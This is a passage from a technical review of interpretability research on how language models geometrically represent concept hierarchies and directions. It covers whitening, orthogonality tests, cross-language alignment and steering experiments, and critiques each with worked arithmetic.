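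Park and colleagues tested whether the categories have vectors by estimating each one from 70% of its words and projecting the other 30% onto it. The projections are scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out words were close to 1 for most categories, and random words were close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the values for the held-out words fell to about 0.

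This is good evidence that the words of a category share a component, because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space would give 0. The result may be inflated, though, because the paper doesn't describe a rule for keeping variants of a word on the same side of the split. "Dogs" could be a training word and "dog" a held-out one.

Next, they added a vector for the contrast between two categories to the context embedding and measured how the log-odds changed for pairs of words. They scaled each vector to length 1. The table gives means and standard deviations over all pairs.

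| Vector added | Words compared | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Plant⇒animal | Plants and animals | 5.13 ± 1.17 |
| Plant⇒animal | Mammals and reptiles | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid⇒solid | Fluids and solids | 9.83 ± 1.11 |
| Fluid⇒solid | Crystals and foods | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist⇒contestant | Scientists and contestants | 14.42 ± 0.95 |
| Scientist⇒contestant | Athletes and players | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

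On average, the plant⇒animal vector makes animal words much more likely than plant words and hardly favors reptiles over mammals. As in the "king" experiment, these changes don't depend on the context.

The standard deviations fit the theory less well. Under the theory, adding the vector should not change the log-odds between any two animal words. After whitening, every direction has variance 1 over the vocabulary, so adding any unit vector changes the log-odds between two random tokens with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. For the mammal–reptile pairs, the average change is near zero, but the standard deviation is 1.22, only a little less than for random tokens. A change of 1.22 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by 3.4.

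### Nonsense categories pass the test

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a forum post, reran the published code on categories that shouldn't show any hierarchy. One test used five ChatGPT-generated lists of random objects, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus", as subcategories of a larger nonsense category. In the two-dimensional plots that Park and colleagues had used for animals, these lists produced the same right angles. Emotions did too, so joy looked unrelated to sadness rather than opposed to it.

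Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the criticism in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They found the same geometry for animal categories when they replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. They concluded that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", because whitening makes nearly all vectors almost orthogonal.

They also criticize the claim that a set of categories such as {mammal, bird, fish} forms a simplex, the generalization of a triangle or tetrahedron. This objection is right. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and a handful of points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a simplex. Park, the first author of the hierarchy paper, replied that the contribution lies in defining vectors with a length. Under the theory, each category's words should then cluster at a corner. Park added that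 the words are somewhat dispersed in practice.

A reader of the forum post suspected that ChatGPT's random words were not random enough, because they depend on how the model generates text. This reader drew tokens from Gemma's vocabulary instead and again found simplices, but smaller ones than for animals. The smaller size is expected, because the average of n unrelated whitened vectors has a length of about √(d/n), or 4.5 for 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, while a component that all the words share doesn't shrink in the average. We can therefore learn something about meaning from the size of a simplex, but not from its existence alone.

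### A toy hierarchy of six letters

Golechha and colleagues illustrate their argument with a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose whitened vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. They call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and the rest "rubes". Token *a* is also the only member of "lant", a subcategory of bleggs. They write the vector for "blegg" as *a* + *b* + *c* and the vector for "lant" as *a*, and state that "blegg" is orthogonal to "lant" minus "blegg".

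With these vectors it isn't. The dot product is

(a + b + c)ᵀ(a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2.

The sum has the wrong length. In the theory, a concept vector's dot product with each of its words must equal the vector's own squared length. The sum has a dot product of 1 with each blegg but a squared length of 3. The average, (a + b + c)/3, has 1/3 for both. Using it gives

((a + b + c)/3)ᵀ(a − (a + b + c)/3) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

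so the example works after all, and with it the objection that an invented hierarchy can satisfy the theorem exactly.

Six vectors can't all be orthogonal after centering, because centering makes them add up to zero. Whitening leaves every pair with a cosine of −0.2. If we scale the vectors back to length 1, the average blegg has a dot product of 0.2 with a and a squared length of 0.2, so the relation still holds exactly.

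### How orthogonal whitened vectors have to be

Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal or give every pair the same cosine. However, it determines how far from orthogonal the vectors are on average.

If the rows of a matrix G are V centered and whitened token vectors in d dimensions, then GᵀG = V·I. The squared dot products over all pairs of rows, including each row with itself, sum to V²d. This is because they are the squared entries of GGᵀ, which have the same sum as the squared entries of GᵀG.

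Now suppose that all the vectors are equally long. Their squared lengths add up to Vd, so each has squared length d, and the V pairs of a row with itself contribute Vd². The other V(V − 1) pairs share what is left, V²d − Vd². Dividing by the number of these pairs, and by d² to turn dot products into cosines, gives a root-mean-square cosine of

√((V − d) / (d(V − 1))).

For d = 2,048 and V = 256,000, which are close to Gemma-2B's values, this is 0.022. Random directions in the same space give almost the same value, 1/√2048. Real token vectors differ in length, so the result is approximate, but the derivation does not depend on what the model has learned.

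No arrangement of 256,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions has a smaller root-mean-square cosine than the whitened vectors. They would be nearly orthogonal on average whether the model was trained, shuffled or random, so this average near-orthogonality is not evidence about concepts.

The model's training can still determine which pairs depart from the average. For each token, the squared cosines with all other tokens add up to V/d − 1 on average, which is 124 here. If that total were spread evenly, every pair would have a cosine of size 0.022. But a token could also have a cosine of 0.5 with 200 related tokens. Those would account for 50 of the 124, and the cosines with the rest would only need to fall to about 0.017. This arrangement has a lot of structure and the even one has none, but the overall figure is the same for both.

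This baseline doesn't by itself explain the result for "animal" and "mammal" minus "animal". If two concept vectors a and m are unrelated and equally long, then aᵀm is about 0, and the cosine between a and m − a is

−‖a‖² / (‖a‖ · √2‖a‖) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

The result is 0 only if the child vector contains the parent vector as a component. In the random and nonsense examples, this happens because both vectors are computed from the same words. High dimensionality doesn't produce it.

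### Shared words and the new controls

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. Park and colleagues then added controls that replaced each true parent with a random category, shuffled the token vectors, or estimated every category from its own random 70% of words. The table gives the cosine between the parent vector and the difference vector (child minus parent).

| Token vectors | Parent | Words used | Cosine |
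|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | True | All | Near 0 |
| Gemma's own | Random | All | Far below 0 |
| Shuffled | True | All | Near 0 |
| Gemma's own | True | 70% | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | True | 70% | Around −0.2 |

Park and colleagues cite the random parents as evidence that the orthogonality is not just an effect of high dimensionality. The control does rule out the simplest objection, that any two vectors would be orthogonal. But when the child and parent vectors are unrelated and equal in length, the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference is −0.71 by arithmetic, so the control shows little more than that a random parent is unrelated to the child. It does not show whether a child's vector contains its true parent's vector because of meaning or because of shared words.

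Shuffling answers that question, and with all the words included the answer favors the critics. After shuffling, a child category might hold the vectors of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", while its parent holds those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The cosine is still near 0, and Park and colleagues derive why. Suppose that the vectors are unrelated, with squared length d, and that a parent has N words, n of which also belong to the child. Let p and c be the two averages. Each of the child's words meets itself once among the parent's words, so

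cᵀp = n · d / (nN) = d/N,

which is also ‖p‖². Hence pᵀ(c − p) = 0 for any list and any sublist.

The 70% samples break this inclusion. Only about 70% of the words in the child's sample are also in the parent's, so for unrelated vectors cᵀp falls to 0.7‖p‖². If the parent has r times as many words as the child, the cosine becomes

−0.3 / √(r − 0.4).

This is −0.24 when the parent is twice the child's size and −0.14 when the parent is five times the child's size, which fits the value of around −0.2 for shuffled vectors.

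With Gemma's own vectors, the cosine stayed near 0. If a mammal word is missing from the animal sample, the other animal words apparently compensate because their vectors are similar. Plurals and capitalized forms of the missing word could explain part of this effect, but the difference from the shuffled vectors is real and refutes the claim that random data behave the same way in every test.

### Which claims survive

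The 70% control shows that the words of a category have something in common. It is much weaker evidence that the model represents the hierarchy by orthogonality. Suppose that a parent's N words divide completely into child categories, and that child i has nᵢ words with average cᵢ. The parent's average p is then the weighted average of the cᵢ, so

Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) pᵀ(cᵢ − p) = pᵀ(p − p) = 0.

This identity holds for any vectors, any origin and any inner product. Plain category averages therefore satisfy the orthogonality relation automatically when the results are averaged over siblings. Park and colleagues' estimates are only similar to averages, and they left out small categories, so the identity holds only approximately in their experiment. Still, neither semantics nor training is needed to explain an average cosine near 0. Only the scatter of individual children around 0 could be informative.

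Even a small scatter might not distinguish real subcategories from arbitrary ones. The average of fifty randomly chosen animals is the animal average plus noise, and in 2,048 dimensions that noise is almost orthogonal to the animal average. A random group should therefore pass the test about as well as mammals do. Comparing the two would show whether real subcategories differ from random groups on this test, but neither side reports doing so.

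Shared words also affect the intervention numbers. Park and colleagues estimated those vectors from all the words in each category and then measured the effect on the same words. If we take two groups of 100 unrelated whitened vectors and add the unit vector that points from one average to the other, the average log-odds between the groups rise by

√(2048/100 + 2048/100) ≈ 6.4.

Two subgroups within the same group don't change relative to each other on average. Meaningless word lists of the right size could therefore produce results similar to 5.13 and −0.06. The paper doesn't report these numbers for shuffled lists, and a test on held-out words would be more convincing.

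Similarity between siblings is better evidence than similarity between parents and children. "Mammal" and "bird" should have a positive cosine because both contain the "animal" component. In Gemma, the cosines between categories followed their distances in WordNet. After shuffling, parents and children still resembled each other because they shared words, but siblings were nearly orthogonal. Together with the held-out projections, these results show that whitened unembedding vectors reflect WordNet's categories.

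The case for whitening is less clear. Park and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma's vectors with centering alone, and the cosines were no longer close to 0. But for plain averages, the weighted average over siblings would be 0 with or without whitening. The nonzero cosines must therefore come from the scatter, the omitted categories or the inverse covariance in the estimator. The estimator is a likely cause, since it stays close to the plain average only when the words vary about equally in all directions, which whitening encourages. The comparison therefore changes both the inner product and the estimator's behavior.

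### Joy and sadness

The critics expected the vectors for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. Park replied that their plot contained no estimate of the joy vector, since it showed joy words in the plane spanned by "sadness" and "all emotions". Using the critics' word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness and 0.68 between sadness and sadness minus joy. The last two vectors are therefore not orthogonal, although they looked orthogonal in the plot. The 0.68 doesn't support the theory either, since unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0.71.

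According to a comment under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues also argued by email that joy and sadness are causally separable, because some contexts should make both more likely, and that their vectors therefore need not be opposed. The measured cosine of 0.22 does not fit this argument well, since separable concepts should be orthogonal and 0.22 is ten times the typical cosine between whitened tokens.

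A simpler explanation is that both lists contain emotion words. Suppose one coordinate represents emotion in general and another represents pleasantness, with joy at (1, 0.8) and sadness at (1, −0.8). Their cosine is 0.22. Measured from their midpoint, (1, 0), their cosine is −1, but this would be true of any two distinct vectors. Joy and sadness can look similar or opposed depending on whether they are compared with the whole vocabulary or with other emotions, and neither cosine shows whether the model treats them as opposites.

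The theory represents a contrast by a difference, so one would add joy minus sadness to steer toward joy and subtract it to steer toward sadness. The critics also worried that steering both ways is impossible if opposites look orthogonal. That would be a problem if one steered by adding and subtracting the joy vector alone.

### Hierarchies from word counts

Even if the hierarchy in Gemma's vectors is real, it may simply result from which words appear together in text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start by observing that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. On English Wikipedia, this tendency fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet.

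They fitted a curve to the decline and built artificial word vectors from the curve alone, so each vector reflected only a word's position in WordNet. They applied Park and colleagues' estimator to these vectors with the same 70% samples. The parent vector was again nearly orthogonal to the child vector minus the parent vector, but not exactly so, even without noise. Random parents gave clearly different values.

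Park and colleagues derive orthogonality from the requirement that a concept vector change one concept and leave others alone. Nava and Wyart show that vectors can be nearly orthogonal without meeting this requirement. Since the sibling identity also holds for their artificial vectors, the match with Gemma is weak evidence that co-occurrence in particular is responsible.

Their other prediction is more demanding. They prove that, if co-occurrence depends only on distance in a regular tree, the main directions of variation among the word vectors separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In a small tree of organisms, for example, these directions should separate plants from animals before separating birds from fish.

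Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched the predicted directions much better than shuffled vectors did. They also did better than a stricter control that reassigned each tree's 15 vectors to different positions within that tree. The match persisted when Nava and Wyart centered the vectors without whitening them, so it doesn't depend on the whitened inner product. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match was much weaker but still above the controls. These results are stronger evidence for a hierarchy than near-zero cosines are.

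### The same test inside other models

Park and colleagues tested only the final layer's unembedding vectors. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in activations as part of *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, their study of 44 vision and language models. They represented each concept by an average activation and took parent and child concepts from WordNet.

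| Reference concept | Child and reference | Child minus reference, and reference | Two siblings, each minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parent | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Random concept | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.73 |

Shang and colleagues' random-reference control has the same weakness as the random parents in Gemma, because −0.71 is the value for unrelated vectors of equal length. They conclude that the pattern isn't generic because it doesn't appear with random references.

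The results for true parents may also be partly arithmetic. If a parent's vector is close to the average of its children's vectors, the 0.00 follows from the sibling identity. The −0.30 would also follow, because k vectors that have equal length after their mean is subtracted have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 for four children and −0.25 for five. A shuffled control that preserves the relation between parents and their children's averages would show how much of the pattern this arithmetic leaves unexplained.

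Shang and colleagues whitened the activations with the activations' covariance and described this as following the 2023 paper on the causal inner product. That paper used the covariance of the unembedding vectors, and its argument for that choice doesn't apply to activations.

### Tools built on the hierarchy result

Park and colleagues suggested that sparse autoencoders might work better if they took hierarchy into account. The vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily, so an autoencoder may have trouble separating them. The vectors for "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" should be easier to tell apart.

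*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) formalizes the idea as conditional orthogonality, which requires features from different levels of a hierarchy to be orthogonal but allows features from the same level to overlap. The paper uses this condition to test whether sparse autoencoders can recover concepts arranged in this way.

Muchane and colleagues, who found coherent features in Gemma's unembedding vectors only after whitening, also used a two-level design in which each top-level feature has its own low-level features. They included a penalty to encourage orthogonality, but removing it made no obvious difference. A hierarchical design can evidently be useful even if enforcing orthogonality adds little.

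Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that Park and colleagues define a concept only by the words that fall under it. Xiong defines it by attributes instead, so "bird" might mean something that has feathers, lays eggs and can fly. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes exceed their thresholds. A more specific concept has more attributes and therefore a smaller region.

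This approach still depends on the origin. Xiong shows that shifting all the vectors by the same amount can set every threshold to zero if the attribute directions are linearly independent, much as Park and colleagues choose an origin at which words outside a category score zero. But the regions don't require parent and child vectors to be orthogonal, so the artifact from shared words doesn't undermine them. One can test the attribute directions by checking whether they correctly classify words not used to estimate them.

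## Moving concept directions between languages in 17 models

In the four-word example, the step from "king" to "queen" equals the step from "roi" to "reine", so an English gender direction would work unchanged in French. In real models, the two steps are only approximately equal. Acharya and colleagues asked whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept direction from one language to another. They used 17 open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, SmolLM, OLMoE and JetMoE families. The four language pairs were English–French, Spanish–German, French–German and French–Spanish.

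### Whitening, then rotating

A concept direction here is the average difference between a model's activations for the two words in each pair. The alignment method multiplies these directions by

(M + αI)^(−1/2), with α = 0.1,

where M is the average of γγᵀ over unembedding vectors. It then looks for the rotation R that brings the first language's directions xᵢ as close as possible to the second language's directions yᵢ. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of the sum of yᵢxᵢᵀ is USVᵀ, the best rotation is R = UVᵀ.

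A rotation preserves angles. If gender and tense are orthogonal in English but have a cosine of 0.5 in French, no rotation can map both English directions onto the French ones. Whitening changes the angles and might remove the mismatch. Suppose an invertible matrix B maps the first language's vectors to the second's. Their covariances then satisfy Σ₂ = BΣ₁Bᵀ, and after whitening each language with its own covariance, the map becomes

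Q = Σ₂^(−1/2) B Σ₁^(1/2).

Multiplying out gives QQᵀ = I, so Q preserves all angles and the Procrustes step can find it.

This argument works only if each language has its own covariance. If the two languages share one matrix Σ, the whitened map preserves angles only when BΣBᵀ = Σ, which may not hold. A model uses a single unembedding matrix for all its languages, so the two covariances can't be read off its overall statistics.

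### A control with the same eigenvalues

Any improvement in alignment from whitening may have nothing to do with language, because shrinking a few dominant directions can make an estimate less noisy regardless of which directions they are. To test this, Acharya and colleagues kept the eigenvalues of their matrix and replaced its eigenvectors with random orthogonal ones, using five random seeds.

In two dimensions, the control might replace diag(4, 0.25) with

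[[2.125, 1.875], [1.875, 2.125]].

Both matrices have the eigenvalues 4 and 0.25, but the high-variance direction is (1, 0) in the first and (1, 1) in the second. Whitening with either one halves one direction and doubles another, but only the first matrix shrinks the direction in which the data vary most. If the real matrix did better than the randomized one, its directions would matter.

Whitened alignment did no better than its randomized version. Over the 68 combinations of model and language pair, whitened alignment beat unwhitened alignment in 50.3% of comparisons, and the randomized version did so in 51.0%. A test of the difference gave p = 0.95. Whitening raised cosine similarity by about 0.001 on average.

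Win rates so close to 50% suggest that neither version improved the alignment, so the eigenvalues didn't help. This is a simpler reading than that of Acharya and colleagues, who conclude that the method acts as spectral regularization, meaning that only the eigenvalues matter.

### How much whitening was left

A regularization of 0.1 can be negligible or dominant, depending on the scale of the unembedding vectors. The eigenvalues of M average to the mean squared entry of those vectors. If a typical entry is 0.02, a common scale for initial weights, the average eigenvalue is 0.0004. If the largest is 100 times that, or 0.04, then after adding 0.1 to every eigenvalue, whitening weights the smallest directions only about 18% more than the largest one, since √(0.14/0.1) is about 1.18.

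The eigenvalues in Llama-3.2-1B span a factor of about 14,000, so full whitening without regularization would weight the two extremes differently by a factor of 118. If the regularization value of 0.1 meant a tenth of the average eigenvalue instead of an absolute number, the factor would be about 31 in the same example, and whitening would still have a strong effect.

On the absolute reading, the real and randomized matrices would both be close to a multiple of the identity, so both would give nearly the same alignment as no whitening. Win rates would then be near 50% and the gain near zero even if the theory were correct. The measured gain of 0.001 fits this explanation, but it also fits a strong whitening step that doesn't help. Repeating the test with a range of α, expressed as multiples of the average eigenvalue, would distinguish these explanations.

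A fixed α also makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying every unembedding vector by 10 and dividing every context embedding by 10 leaves all logits unchanged, but it makes M 100 times larger, so the same α is 100 times weaker relative to M. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers should check such symmetries for the whole analysis, not just its first step. Even when each step is reasonable by itself, one absolute length or threshold restricts what the final result can mean.

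### The inverse on the wrong side

The test also applied the matrix to the wrong kind of vector. Differences between activations are displacements on the context side, while the causal inner product whitens differences between unembedding vectors. As Nguyen and Leng write out, the two kinds need opposite transformations:

ḡ = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) γ̄ and l̄ = Cov(γ)^(1/2) λ̄.

Both formulas give the same vector when λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, as in the theory of Park and colleagues. Acharya and colleagues applied an inverse square root to activation differences, but under the theory they should have applied the square root.

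For example, if Cov(γ) = diag(4, 0.25) and the word-side direction γ̄ is (1, 1), the corresponding context-side direction λ̄ is (0.25, 4), whose second coordinate is 16 times the first. The correct transformation maps λ̄ to (0.5, 2), reducing this ratio to 4, while the inverse square root maps it to (0.125, 8), raising the ratio to 64 and moving the vector further from the shared representation.

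Using M instead of the covariance is a smaller departure, because the two differ only by μμᵀ, where μ is the mean unembedding vector.

If a concept has the same direction in both languages, no rotation is needed, and the cosine is 1 with or without whitening. The causal inner product is meant to separate language from gender, not to correct a gender direction that differs between languages. The null result is therefore useful to anyone considering this method, but it is weak evidence about the inner product.

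### Where the directions lie

After the alignment test failed, Acharya and colleagues examined how concept directions are distributed over the eigenvectors of M. They ordered the eigenvectors from high to low variance and, for each k, compared the first k eigenvectors' share of a direction's squared length with their share of the total variance. Their score, the Gini deviation, is zero when the two shares match for every k. It is negative when the direction lies more in the low-variance eigenvectors and positive when it lies more in the high-variance ones.

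"Variance" here means variance of the unembedding vectors. These vectors differ little between tokens along a direction in the tail, so moving an activation in that direction changes the logits little. Activations may still vary a lot along it.

The score was negative for activation differences in all 17 models. The average was −0.282, with a range from −0.076 in OLMoE to −0.436 in SmolLM2. Differences between unembedding vectors for the same kinds of concept gave the opposite sign, with an average of +0.090 over the 11 models that had suitable single-token pairs. Random pairs of tokens don't explain the positive values:

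| Model | Random token pairs | Concept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.095 | +0.046 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.124 | +0.103 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.117 | +0.073 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.071 | +0.056 |

The negative values for activations also need a baseline, because completely random directions score below zero, between −0.16 and −0.21 in the Qwen models. This happens because a random direction spreads its length evenly over the eigenvectors, while the top eigenvectors have more than an even share of the variance. Concept directions scored −0.396 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with −0.186 for random directions, but only −0.216 in Qwen3-0.6B, compared with −0.170 for random directions.

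Across the models, concept directions scored 0.082 lower than random directions of the same length, so most of the main result of −0.282 would appear without any learned structure. Concept directions lay further in the tail than random directions in all except four of the 17 models: both Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

The pattern held for other concepts and other ways of computing the covariance. Fifteen further categories, including animal sounds, antonyms and parts of objects, averaged −0.278. Subtracting the mean from M changed this to −0.288. Weighting tokens by frequency lowered the average for the original concepts to about −0.35, so rare tokens do not explain the pattern. In two instruction-tuned models, the score was close to the base model's.

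The average was −0.009 at the embedding layer, −0.171 at layer 0, −0.295 halfway through the model and −0.277 at the end. Judging by the Qwen baselines, the drop between the embedding layer and layer 0 only brings the directions to about the level of random ones, and they move further into the tail in later layers.

### Features and probes as a check

Subtracting averages might itself favor some directions, so Acharya and colleagues tried two other ways to find a concept's direction. One method chose the sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed most between the two sides of a concept, and used the vectors that those features add to the reconstruction. In Gemma 2 2B, the average score was −0.230. Nine of the 27 concepts shared a feature with another concept, including five that shared the same one. Without those nine, the average was −0.240. Features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1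 8B also scored below zero.

Linear probes scored −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B, with an average accuracy above 99%. But random directions scored −0.175 in Qwen, so its probes hardly differ from chance on this measure. The −0.230 for Gemma's features may also be close to the random baseline. The top tenth of Gemma's eigenvectors captures about 40% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Qwen, and this greater concentration pushes random directions' scores further below zero. The agreement among the three methods is therefore weaker than it appears from their signs and small p-values.

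Probes also can't serve as an independent check on displacements, because they are a different kind of object. A probe transforms like an unembedding vector, so the theory gives no reason to expect it in the tail with the displacements. Yao and colleagues prove that converting probes to displacements in a way that respects every invertible change of coordinates requires extra structure, such as an inner product. They add that the usual penalty on squared probe weights already introduces Euclidean geometry.

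Acharya and colleagues used such a penalty. As it grows stronger, a logistic probe's weights turn toward the difference in means, which may explain why their probes resembled displacements. The probes also failed on Gemma 2 9B, where their accuracy was at chance for 21 of 26 concepts. Acharya and colleagues suspect the cause is an interaction between RMSNorm and the uncentered activations. An intercept can in principle absorb a common offset, but large, poorly scaled inputs can still make a probe hard to fit.

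### What λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ predicts

The causal inner product predicts opposite locations for the two kinds of direction. This is an inference from the formulas, and Acharya and colleagues do not report it.

Let eᵢ be an eigenvector of Cov(γ) with variance vᵢ. If a word-side direction has component cᵢ along eᵢ, then the converted direction λ̄ has component cᵢ/vᵢ. The difference between two random tokens has an average cᵢ² of 2vᵢ, so most of its squared length lies in high-variance directions. After conversion, the average is 2vᵢ/vᵢ² = 2/vᵢ, so most of the squared length lies in low-variance directions.

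With variances of 4 and 0.25, the first direction holds 94% of the average squared length before conversion and 6% after it. Its share falls because the theory requires selective control, meaning that a vector should change only one concept. Moving along a high-variance direction changes many tokens' logits by different amounts, so the vector should have little component along such a direction unless changing the concept requires it.

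The prediction gets the signs right but not the sizes. Mistral-7B has the widest spread of eigenvalues among the 17 models, a factor of about 284,000, so the formula predicts that its context-side directions lie deep in the tail. Its score was only −0.199, one of the four weak cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, concept directions were slightly less far into the tail than random ones by a second measure.

The activation differences are also not quite the theory's λ̄, which compares contexts that make "queen" or "king" likely as the *next* word. The model uses the final activation at the word "queen" to predict what follows it. The two may be related, for example because gender affects later pronouns, but the formula doesn't connect them exactly. The formula also applies only to the last layer, while the lowest average score was halfway through the models.

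Attention sinks may also contribute. These are tokens that receive a lot of attention without adding much content, and they usually form at the start of the input. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that the tail of the embedding and unembedding matrices carries the signals behind them. Activations for single words, read without a surrounding sentence, could contain these signals, in which case the differences between activations would lie partly in the tail for reasons unrelated to the concepts. Repeating the measurement with words inside sentences would test this.

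### Steering with the loud and quiet parts

Acharya and colleagues suggest that grammar lies in the high-variance directions and word meaning in the low-variance ones. To test this, they took the parts of each concept direction that lie in the top and bottom tenths of eigenvectors. They added each part at four layers between 50% and 87% of the way through a model and measured the rise in perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages. For each model, the table shows the setting with the largest effect size among those they kept. The effect size is the average difference between the two parts, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across concepts.

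| Model | Strength | High-variance part | Low-variance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | +383% | +223% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | +4.6% | +2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5 | +2.4% | +1.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | +5.6% | +5.1% |

The difference was significant in every model except Mistral. These settings come from a sweep of 30. Acharya and colleagues kept the 13 where neither part raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, a limit they chose after running the sweep. Seven of the 13 differences were significant, all in the expected direction, though they did not correct for the number of tests. The only significant reversal was in Qwen2.5 at strength 20, which the limit excludes because the low-variance part raised perplexity by about 197,000%.

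Dropping settings where the model has collapsed is sensible, because incoherent outputs are hard to compare. But the expected effect has a simpler explanation than grammar. Adding a unit vector u to the final activation changes the logits by uᵀγ(y), and the variance of this change over the vocabulary is uᵀCov(γ)u. High-variance directions therefore disturb the predictions more by definition. In Gemma 2 2B, the top tenth of directions holds 39.8% of the variance and the bottom tenth 1.6%, so adding a vector of the same length at the last layer would spread the logits about five times as widely along the top directions. Later layers complicate this calculation when the vector is added halfway through the model, but part of it passes through the residual stream unchanged.

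Gentler steering is useful only if it still changes the concept. Acharya and colleagues say they have not tested whether low-variance steering keeps its strength. Comparing the low-variance and high-variance parts when their side effects are equal, as Sadeghi and Becker did for corrected steering vectors, would show whether the low-variance part is better or just weaker.

The grammar experiment gives more direct evidence, though the differences are small. Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize 13 parts of speech from activations for 6,585 English words, using only the top or bottom tenth of directions. The top tenth gave higher accuracy than the bottom tenth in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 62.8% with the top tenth, 57.6% with the bottom tenth, 58.4% with random subspaces of the same size, and 83.5% with all directions.

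In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the bottom directions also did better than random ones (62.5% against 60.2%). The main result was reversed in the two Qwen2.5 models, by 1.9 and 1.4 points, and stayed reversed when the cutoff was changed to 5% or 20%. Qwen3-4B matched the majority of models in English but showed the reversal on Chinese text. Parts of speech are spread widely over the spectrum, with at most a mild concentration toward its upper end.

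### Languages as concepts

The alignment test moved concepts between languages. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov and colleagues instead treated the difference between two languages as the concept and asked whether the 28 resulting directions were separable. They took translations among English, German, French and Spanish from a bilingual lexicon and used Google Translate for the other four languages. They kept only single-token words.

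Most word pairs held out when estimating a direction aligned with it better than random pairs did. The alignment was clear for English–French and German–English and weaker for Dutch–Swedish. Similar languages share many spellings, so their word pairs have smaller differences to average.

The directions also worked as probes on Wikipedia text. Directions that involved French or Spanish separated French contexts from Spanish ones, while male⇒female and German⇒English mostly didn't. Unexpectedly, Italian⇒Portuguese separated them too. Marinov and colleagues attribute this to shared linguistic structure under the causal inner product, but the score is the ordinary dot product γ̄ᵀλ, which doesn't use that inner product. Plausibly, this happens because Spanish shares more vocabulary and spelling with Portuguese than French does, so a direction toward Portuguese also points partly toward Spanish.

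They say that the causal inner product reduces the overlap between language directions, but they show heatmaps only for that inner product. Without the ordinary cosines for comparison, readers can't tell how much whitening changed the overlap. Ordinary cosines already worked fairly well in LLaMA-2 but failed in Gemma-2B, so they might have worked or failed in Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen3.

Within each family, the four languages formed a tetrahedron that was nearly orthogonal to the family's own direction. Marinov and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of families and languages. The objections to the WordNet experiments apply to both the tetrahedron and its near-orthogonality to the family direction, since a family's word list contains the lists of its languages. The observation that similar languages lie closer together is more informative, though shared tokens could explain it without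 a hierarchy.

Marinov and colleagues suggest that the overlaps could help predict side effects between languages. A safety filter built for English, for example, might partly carry over to Spanish or Portuguese. They did not test such a filter, and all eight languages use the Latin alphabet.

Separability would not guarantee such a transfer. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0, 0) in English and (0, 1, 0) in French, while the language direction is (0, 0, 1). The language direction is orthogonal to the gender direction in both languages, yet the English gender direction has no effect on gender in French. Testing whether a concept carries over requires comparing its directions in the two languages or steering the model in one language with the vector from the other.

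## Dual steering with the covariance of the current prediction

The causal inner product uses the same matrix in every context, but the same change to λ can greatly alter one prediction and hardly affect another, depending on which tokens are already probable. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues therefore replace Cov(γ), the basis of their 2023 estimate, with Cov[γ | λ], the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction. Their method, dual steering, recomputes this matrix after every small step.

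### Two sets of coordinates for a prediction

Park and colleagues measure the distance between two context embeddings by how much the output probabilities differ. Let φ(λ) be the expected unembedding vector, the average of γ(y) weighted by P(y | λ). Taking logarithms in the softmax formula and averaging gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two predictions:

KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = log Z(λ′) − log Z(λ) − φ(λ)ᵀ(λ′ − λ).

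The gradient of log Z is φ, so one can describe a prediction by either λ or φ. These are the primal and dual coordinates of information geometry, which studies families of probability distributions as geometric spaces. A straight line in one coordinate system is generally a curve in the other.

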